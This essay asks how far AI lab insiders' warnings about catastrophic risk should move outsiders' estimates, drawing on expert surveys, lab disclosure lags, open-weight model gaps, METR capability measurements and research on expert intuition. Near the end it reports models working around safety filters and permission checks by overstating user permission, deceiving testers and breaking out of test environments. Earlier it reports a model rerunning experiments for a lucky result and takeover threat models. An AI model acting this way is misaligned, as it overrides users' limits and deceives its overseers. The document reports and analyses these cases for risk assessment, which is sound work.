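The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, so most are not lab insiders. In the panel's ninth survey, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They asked this once assuming slow progress up to 2030, where AI is only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers.

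| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2100 is five times higher in the rapid case than in the slow one. But an insider's news about capabilities should usually change an estimate by less than that, because hardly anyone starts out certain that progress will be slow. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the panel's first survey, in 2025, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves about half for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. Learning for certain that progress will be rapid would raise it to 10%, which is 1.3 to 2.6 times as high, and learning that progress will be slow would cut it to 2%.

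This calculation is rough because it combines averages and medians from surveys taken months apart. Experts have probably also become more confident of rapid progress since 2025, and anyone who already expects it has less to learn from an insider. Still, the result is close to what Carlsmith's steps give, where raising the probability of the capability step from 65% to 95% multiplies the total by about 1.5.

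Hubinger's estimate is well outside this range. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 5% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that it kills everyone by 2036. Knowing how good the next models are can't explain that difference, unless the panel has badly underestimated what rapid progress would lead to. Hubinger must also be more pessimistic than the typical panel member about alignment or how the world will respond.

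The panel's written answers suggest where such differences come from. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Both groups could well expect smaller disasters, since the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

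### Where the disagreement lies

Inside evidence would matter more if experts mainly disagreed about what today's systems can do. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps. They gave higher figures than Carlsmith for capability (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment (58%), but only 25% for serious harm, 5% for takeover and 40% for catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%. An insider who showed them frightening test results would mostly be arguing for things they already thought likely. Even if they became certain of those first three steps, their total would rise only about 2.4 times.

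Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner also reviewed Carlsmith's report, before either worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65% and Aschenbrenner at 0.5%. They disagreed most about takeover, which Kokotajlo put at 95% and Aschenbrenner at 20%. Evidently, two well-informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of 130 without either person having seen anything inside a frontier lab.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the same thing in public statements. They used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about predictions, and only 19% were about present facts, although such facts made up 39% of the speakers' premises. For instance, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy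 agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about whether its abilities will grow gradually and whether people could recover from a failure.

Private information consists mostly of present facts, so on this evidence it would directly resolve only a minority of the disagreements. That probably understates its value somewhat, because podcast guests can't argue about test results they have never heard of, and a new fact can change what someone believes about causes.

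Experts also start with different ideas of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people working or studying in AI how strongly they agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and found two clusters of belief. One group sees future AI as a tool people can switch off. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

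| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

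Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and safety researchers gave different answers from both. If working in industry taught people something alarming about AI, we would expect industry staff to be more worried than academics, and they weren't. However, industry here means any company that does machine learning, and few of its staff are likely to have seen a frontier lab's unreleased models.

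Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from never having met the arguments. That may be true, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. The link was also weak, with knowledge of the term accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. The survey was small, too. Only about one in ten of those contacted replied, and they included at most around ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

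### When evidence about one step changes another

Carlsmith's method doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This answers the common objection that they aren't independent. Carlsmith's 40% for takeover, for example, is the chance of takeover in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. But people may not fully imagine that world when they choose a number. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says it can make the later steps look less connected to the earlier ones than they are.

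The objection casts doubt on the employee's 11%, which came from changing two figures and leaving the other four alone. If alignment is harder than expected, systems already in use are more likely to do serious harm and may be harder to stop. Raising the probability of serious harm to 75% and of takeover to 50% brings the employee's total to 16%. But noticing alarming behaviour early might lead companies and governments to act. If that lowered the probabilities to 50% and 30%, the total would be 6.5%, only slightly above Carlsmith's original estimate. The employee has seen the misbehaviour, but how far it should raise their estimate depends on how companies and governments respond, which the employee knows little about.

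Other critics think the method makes the starting figure too low. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower estimate. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% sure there will be no such disaster, which the reader thought far too confident. A forecaster replied that good forecasters often split up questions in this way because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Carlsmith again got about 5% with a three-step version, but was by then used to the original numbers, so this was a weak check. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that people would give higher estimates if they thought about what it takes to reach a safe state instead of what it takes to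 avoid a catastrophe.

If these critics are right, everyone's estimate should be higher, including those of outsiders, but insiders would have less to add. Evidence that raises the alignment step from 40% to 60% multiplies the total by 1.5. For someone who already puts that step at 90%, bad news from inside the lab can multiply the total by at most about 1.1.

Carlsmith could now test some of this, having announced a move to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Carlsmith expected to learn a great deal there, but worried about being biased by colleagues and company stock. At the time, Carlsmith also reported being "substantially more worried" about misaligned AI than was typical of Anthropic's leaders and staff, who already had inside access. New estimates for the same six steps would show what that access changed. If insiders' views reflect superior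 knowledge, the capability and alignment figures should change most. A large change in the takeover figure would need another explanation, such as new evidence from outside the lab or the influence of colleagues.

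## Measuring how far ahead of the public the labs are

At Anthropic, Carlsmith will learn things that outsiders don't know, but outsiders will learn many of them a few months later, when the company releases a model or publishes a paper. An insider's informational lead is the time between when the insider learns something relevant to risk and when outsiders learn it. The longer the lead, the longer outsiders must wait to check an insider's claim against public evidence, and until then they have to decide how much to believe it.

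### Choosing between a crystal ball and a job

In a Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris estimates the lead by comparing a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it, to knowing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He judged that the two would help him equally in making AI go well if *n* were 2.5.

This method puts very different kinds of information on one scale, such as a test score, a rumour about a training run and a record of a model misbehaving. The 2.5 months isn't literally a delay, because some of what employees know never becomes public. The method values that knowledge by how much future news would be equally useful. Shlegeris also had a researcher's needs in mind. Knowing exactly how a lab trains its models to behave could save a safety researcher months of work without much changing anyone's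 estimate of the chance of extinction.

The number is a guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. He based it on what employees know about safety work, capabilities and algorithms, and it is close to the median answer from company staff he asked. He doesn't say how many he asked, and would like someone to run a proper survey. Still, a bigger number would make lab employees look more important, so the fact that they gave a small one is slight evidence in its favor.

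Shlegeris also isn't a typical outsider, because his contacts at the labs now and then tell him things that sound like leaks of important secrets. His crystal ball therefore shows future rumours as well as future publications. People who rely on newspapers and company announcements are further behind, so 2.5 months understates the labs' lead over most of the public. It also understates the lead that executives have, because the job he imagines is an ordinary technical one. He guesses that such a job would close more than half the gap between a researcher like him and the company's chief executive.

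### Safety practice, capabilities and algorithms

Shlegeris thinks the most important thing employees know is how their company handles safety, including how it deals with alignment problems and prevents misuse. His examples include character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, and how managers react to evidence of misalignment, including whether they would decide well under pressure. That isn't exactly secret, but it is hard for outsiders to judge.

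Safety practice probably belongs first because releasing a model doesn't reveal it. Outsiders can't tell from a public model's answers which faults the company found during training, or whether a fix removed a fault or only hid it, so employees' lead on these matters may never end.

A commenter on Shlegeris's essay disputed the example, saying that character training is already fairly open. OpenAI writes about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' personas. This weakens the example more than the ranking, because describing the behaviour a company wants doesn't explain how training produces it.

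Shlegeris puts capabilities second. The long leads people usually cite are leads in capabilities. During the seven months or so between GPT-4's pretraining and release, he would have liked to know how much more intelligent it was than people expected. The lead on o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, was about ten months. The work behind it, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

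He thought that by May 2026 such leads had mostly disappeared, because competition was pushing companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Even when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Early access also doesn't guarantee foresight. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was better than most employees of American AI companies had expected.

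He ranks algorithms last, though insiders have had real secrets about them. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. He also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on long tasks wouldn't bring massive gains on its own. Both facts would have helped an outsider predict the pace of progress, but he can't think of a publicly known change in model architecture since GPT-1 that matters for understanding alignment.

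This last judgement may be too dismissive. One commenter pointed out that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before it is clear whether it will succeed, and it seemed to them that the labs had kept many trade secrets from outside researchers. A measure based on release dates leaves out what an employee knows about the ideas a lab is still trying, though many of those ideas fail and the employee can't tell which ones will matter.

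### The gap between closed and downloadable models

Shlegeris argues that labs have few important technical secrets, partly by pointing to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the developers of these models can nearly match closed models with less computing power and worse data, the closed labs' secrets can't be worth very much. Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

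Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. In May, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The group's collection *Open-weight models* also includes narrower comparisons. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, compared hacking abilities.

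| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

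The gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap grew by a month, while AISI's estimate for hacking shrank from an earlier range of 6 to 10 months. The estimates depend more on the choice of test than on the date, and the smaller ones may overstate the open models' abilities. Another commenter on Shlegeris's essay argued that open-weight developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks, and have less reason to keep test questions out of their training data.

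Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes scores weaker evidence of how much the labs know that outsiders don't. A developer can copy an ability this way without learning how the original lab produced it. Shlegeris acknowledges that open-weight developers probably used distillation a lot, so they may be further behind in methods than in results.

These measurements also start from the best *public* closed model, so they leave out anything the labs haven't released. They matter most to outsiders who need to study a model's internal workings. These researchers wait for a lab to release a closed model, and then another four to eight months for a downloadable one of similar ability.

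### Turning months into capability

A two-month lead is a bigger advantage when models are improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how quickly they improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

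If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the best model inside a lab will have a longer horizon than the best public one by a factor of

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

with both times in months. METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, the trend in its first dataset. A more recent figure is four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) takes from MIT Technology Review.

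| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months (Shlegeris's estimate) | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 10 months (o1) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |

For example, if the best public model could handle ten-hour tasks, an employee with a 2.5-month lead would have seen a model that can handle fifteen-hour tasks. That alone should hardly change anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. With a ten-month lead, the employee would have seen a model that can handle tasks of nearly sixty hours, which could plausibly change what they expect AI to do to the economy or to AI research.

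Shlegeris's 2.5 months was an estimate of the value of every kind of information, but the first row uses it as a delay in capability alone. He thinks the capability lead is small now, so 1.5 may be too high even if 2.5 months is right overall.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. METR treats human completion times as exact, although it had to estimate some of them because no human completed the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% error would keep the factor for a 2.5-month lead between about 1.5 and 1.6. Individual models' horizons were much less reliable, but the formula doesn't use them. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

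It is less clear how much progress a given multiple of time horizon represents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was only a few minutes, so doubling it was a smaller achievement than doubling the horizon of a 2026 model.

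METR's tasks are also mostly well-specified problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. In this case the private information, once published, was less alarming than the public charts. If horizons on real work double more slowly than on METR's tasks, every factor in the table is too high for real work.

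METR has begun to test models on less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's November results for public models. According to Newsroom America, the new tasks included designing evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An insider who says the next model is much better at coding may be right, but outsiders can already measure that skill, and the skills that matter more for automating research may be improving at a different rate.

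### Why the lead could shrink or grow

Lab employees know more than the public mostly about their own company. They usually learn about rivals' models when everyone else does, although they hear a lot of gossip from other labs, and internal secrecy keeps them from seeing some of their own employer's work. Shlegeris thinks staff across all the frontier labs share relatively little knowledge that the public lacks. So an Anthropic researcher's warning about Anthropic's safety work draws on much more private information than the same person's warning about the whole industry. Working at a lab can even leave someone less informed. As one commenter on the essay noted, employees who are sure their company has a secret method for achieving some capability may ignore outside research on it.

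Shlegeris expected competition to keep shrinking the labs' lead over the public for a while, but he said the lead could grow again if one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it safely ahead of its rivals. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for internal use. Outsiders would then learn less about AI progress just as it was speeding up.

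Reporting from November 2026 suggests that this may have started. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that unreleased models at both companies are far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models in-house. "Far more powerful" can't go into the formula because it isn't a number of months, but it fits badly with the small capability lead that Shlegeris described in May.

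METR had meanwhile been studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research.

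If the doubling time was four months at the earlier pace, doubling the pace cuts it to two months, and a 2.5-month lead is then worth a factor of 2.4. METR's range gives factors from 1.8 to 3.7. A seven-month delay like GPT-4's would be worth a factor of about 11. These estimates are rough because METR measured the acceleration with Epoch AI's index, not with time horizons.

Outsiders disagreed about how much of this was news. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of these forecasters, Kokotajlo, had until then given a 50% chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's report, they all expected it in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, thought the acceleration had already been obvious. The forecasters' reaction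 suggests that what Anthropic's staff could see had become more useful than 2.5 months of ordinary news, at least for predicting when AI will automate research. Their reaction doesn't show that Anthropic's staff had drawn the right conclusions from what they saw.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the gap between internal and public models will grow by default. He points out that releasing a model takes a lot of work that does nothing for a lab's own research. Staff have to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model in skills such as making slide decks. A lab racing towards superintelligence would rather spend that effort on the next model. It may also fear that each release will provoke a public or government reaction, especially once AI starts to replace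 office workers. However, labs still need revenue, and rivals can take their customers. Patel's argument is strongest for a lab so far ahead that it no longer worries about revenue or competition.

### What labs must disclose and who else could look

SB 53, a California law, requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally, as Shlegeris notes. This gives officials some view of models the public can't use, but the reports aren't public, so they do little for outside researchers. If models' time horizons double every two months, they also nearly triple between reports.

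Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the European market. A lab that keeps a model in-house may therefore not have to send the report until it decides to sell the model.

Patel wants a rule that applies directly to internal use. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days before the lab uses it this way. Employees would still see it first, but outsiders would have time to examine it before it helped build its successor. Some insiders would object that certain models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a lab that can't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build the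 next one. This argument is persuasive for models that might deceive or escape. It is less persuasive for a model that behaves well but could help a terrorist make a weapon, because a lab can vet its staff but not every customer. Patel would give labs time to build safeguards against such misuse before release.

Other people in AI safety propose giving more outsiders some of the access that insiders have. Lab employees can use unreleased models, read incident reports and learn about training methods, but they also have company stock, confidentiality agreements and friends who would dislike public criticism. Labs could give independent researchers the same access without these ties. Supporters argue that the access and the ties come together only because labs choose to combine them. They concede that offering more kinds of access would make security harder, but labs already restrict what different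 employees can see.

Partial insiders would have high access but little lab stock, which helps to tell knowledge from bias. If they were as worried as the staff, stock would be unlikely to explain the staff's worry. If they were much calmer, something other than the evidence both groups had seen would have to explain why the staff worried more.

METR comes closest to this role today. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It isn't fully independent, since these companies give it free access to their models and it needs their agreement to assess them from the inside again.

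Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore still have to rely on others' judgment of the evidence, but they now have METR's and not only that of the company's own employees. Even METR, which saw the full evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

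## Asking whether experience can train this kind of judgement

When evidence has several plausible interpretations, as the evidence METR saw at Anthropic does, conclusions depend heavily on the reader's judgement. Lab staff can argue that their judgement is better because they have spent years training and testing models, even if they can't fully explain what they have learned. People in some professions do develop this kind of tacit judgement, while people in others get no better even after decades of experience. Psychologists have a fairly good idea why, and the difference depends more on the type of work than on the person's intelligence or seniority.

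### When to trust an expert's hunch

Kahneman and Klein (2009) came to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with opposite experiences of intuitive judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and needed no other.

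They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The work must offer cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. In one study, the nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. Hospitals could then teach these cues to new nurses.

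Stock traders lack stable cues because any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Long-range political forecasters lack them too. Philip Tetlock spent years collecting such forecasts and found that highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier sorted professions this way. He found expertise in astronomers, test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. He associated expertise with predictable outcomes, experience, good feedback and judging things that don't change. The last condition is a problem for AI researchers, because the models they judge change every few months. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges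 only under identifiable conditions.

Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think nearly every profession has it. It encourages overconfidence, because people who get good feedback on short-term tasks may feel equally sure about long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. They usually can't tell which of their hunches come from skill, so an insider's confidence is poor evidence that they are right.

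Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment. One early 20th-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true.

### Sorting a lab employee's work

The same person at a lab may do some work like the nurses' and some like the political forecasters'. The table applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions to six such tasks. Training loss, in the top row, measures how badly a model predicts text during training.

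| Task | Stable cues | Feedback | How far experience should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting training loss | Strong, since loss usually falls along a smooth curve | Clear, within hours or weeks | A lot |
| Spotting a failing training run | Strong, such as sudden jumps in loss | Clear, often within days | A lot |
| Guessing an experiment's result | Some, but they vary by topic | Clear for whoever runs the experiment | Somewhat |
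| Judging how useful a model is | Many | Quick on single mistakes, poor on time saved overall | A lot for mistakes, little for time saved |
| Judging whether alignment will hold in a much stronger system | Unknown, since signs in today's models may not carry over | None until the system exists, and possibly misleading then | Little |
| Judging the chance of catastrophe | None that anyone has confirmed | None so far | Hardly at all |

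Researchers have tested people directly on two of these tasks, guessing experiments' results and judging how useful AI tools are.

### Guessing which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. They recruited 25 researchers who study language software to judge which idea in a pair had scored better on a set of standard tests. They assigned five researchers to each of five topics, including alignment and reasoning, and about two-thirds had published on their topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each.

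The majority vote in the five-person panels was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than flipping a coin. Choosing the best performer on each topic after seeing the scores raised accuracy only to 60%. The experts also hardly shared an intuition, since they agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people flipping coins.

Wen and colleagues then trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right, only seven more pairs than the panels. Luck could explain much of that difference, but the model also got 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs right. So stable cues exist, and the experts hadn't learned to use them. This is likely because researchers mostly read about ideas that worked, so they get little feedback on other people's failures, and because people use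 weak cues inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which statistical rules beat human judges in about half the studies and lost in only eight.

Frontier lab staff might do better than these experts, because they see their own company's failed experiments and not only published successes. The experts were also judging short summaries of other people's work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trained smaller models on a similar task, calls research outcomes very hard to predict but says researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work. Even so, an insider who claims good research intuition should be able to show a record of predictions written down before the results came in.

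A surprise in 2025 was more closely related to safety. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further, using only insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers the team surveyed had not predicted this. As *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains, people expect training on a narrow task to change how a model does that task and little else.

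In this case, the specialists already had the model and still wrongly predicted how training it in one setting would affect its behaviour in others. Anyone judging whether alignment will hold in a stronger system has to make the same kind of prediction. But this one result can't show how often researchers guess wrong, because it became famous partly for being surprising.

### Judging how much AI helps

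*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's best-known test of practitioners' impressions. In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result and paid them more for closer predictions.

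| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting | 38% less |
| The programmers, predicting | 24% less |
| The programmers, looking back | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The machine learning experts included people from frontier labs, but as a group they did no better than the economists. The programmers still thought AI had sped them up after it had slowed them down. They had plenty of practice but poor feedback, because someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

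The same programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the biggest gains. Their expertise was fractionated within a single job, because they could rank tasks but were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down overall.

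The slowdown finding is now out of date. It came from programmers using early-2025 tools on huge projects they knew very well, and the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 that eventually covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, though both results could be due to chance.

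METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The true gain was probably larger, so by then the programmers were probably right that AI sped them up. But they had felt much the same in early 2025, when they were wrong.

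Knowing about this mistake may change people's answers. In a later survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered the earlier gap between how much AI seemed to help and how much it did.

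### Staff impressions at Anthropic

Anthropic relies on staff impressions when it assesses its models' risks. In April 2026 it published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't dramatically speed up AI research, mainly because, in employees' daily use, it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic concedes in the system card that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to anyone else, as we would expect if the judgement were tacit.

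Employees should be good at noticing that a model can't yet do a colleague's job, because they see its mistakes quickly. One employee asked the model for a technical tutorial and caught four factual errors in it. In another case, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic published these examples, so outsiders can judge them too.

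Employees' estimates of how much the model speeds up their work are less reliable, for the same reason as those of METR's programmers. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Both figures can be right, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the fourfold figure means and whether having the model is really equivalent to having staff work four times as many hours.

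Anthropic did check some impressions against the facts. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic mostly followed up claims of success, so this check would have missed contributions that nobody noticed. It still suggests that early excitement inside a lab goes beyond the evidence, and an outsider who hears about a new model in its first weeks should allow for that.

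Surveys can also be biased towards reassuring answers. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", which covers anything from almost impossible to nearly even odds. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises that choice and the survey's wording. The survey told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule the danger in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also asked only the five people whose answers implied more risk to clarify what they had meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it had only summaries.

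METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It was sceptical of the survey partly because of what its own trial had shown about programmers.

Records of work can partly make up for the missing feedback. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its projects as in 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding tools alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, Anthropic's staff are correct that AI helps them a great deal, but nobody outside the company can confirm the fourfold figure.

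### Learning from near misses

None of this work involved a catastrophe, and no one's experience of AI has included one either. The best defence of insiders' judgement is that they don't need to see a catastrophe to learn about one. A fire commander learns from many ordinary fires, and from imagining how they could have gone, before facing one that brings a building down. Lab staff see models deceive testers, get round safeguards and break out of secure environments. They often see how close a failure came to doing damage, while outsiders see only the cases a company chooses to describe.

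Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives some idea of this material. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, it worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had allowed. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. A person who reads hundreds of such cases may well learn to recognise trouble sooner than someone who reads a one-paragraph summary.

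Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", after incidents in its security tests, including the break-ins that Marks had pointed to. That supports the defence, since people were learning from near misses. But Anthropic had disclosed the incidents that prompted the change, so outsiders could revise their estimates too.

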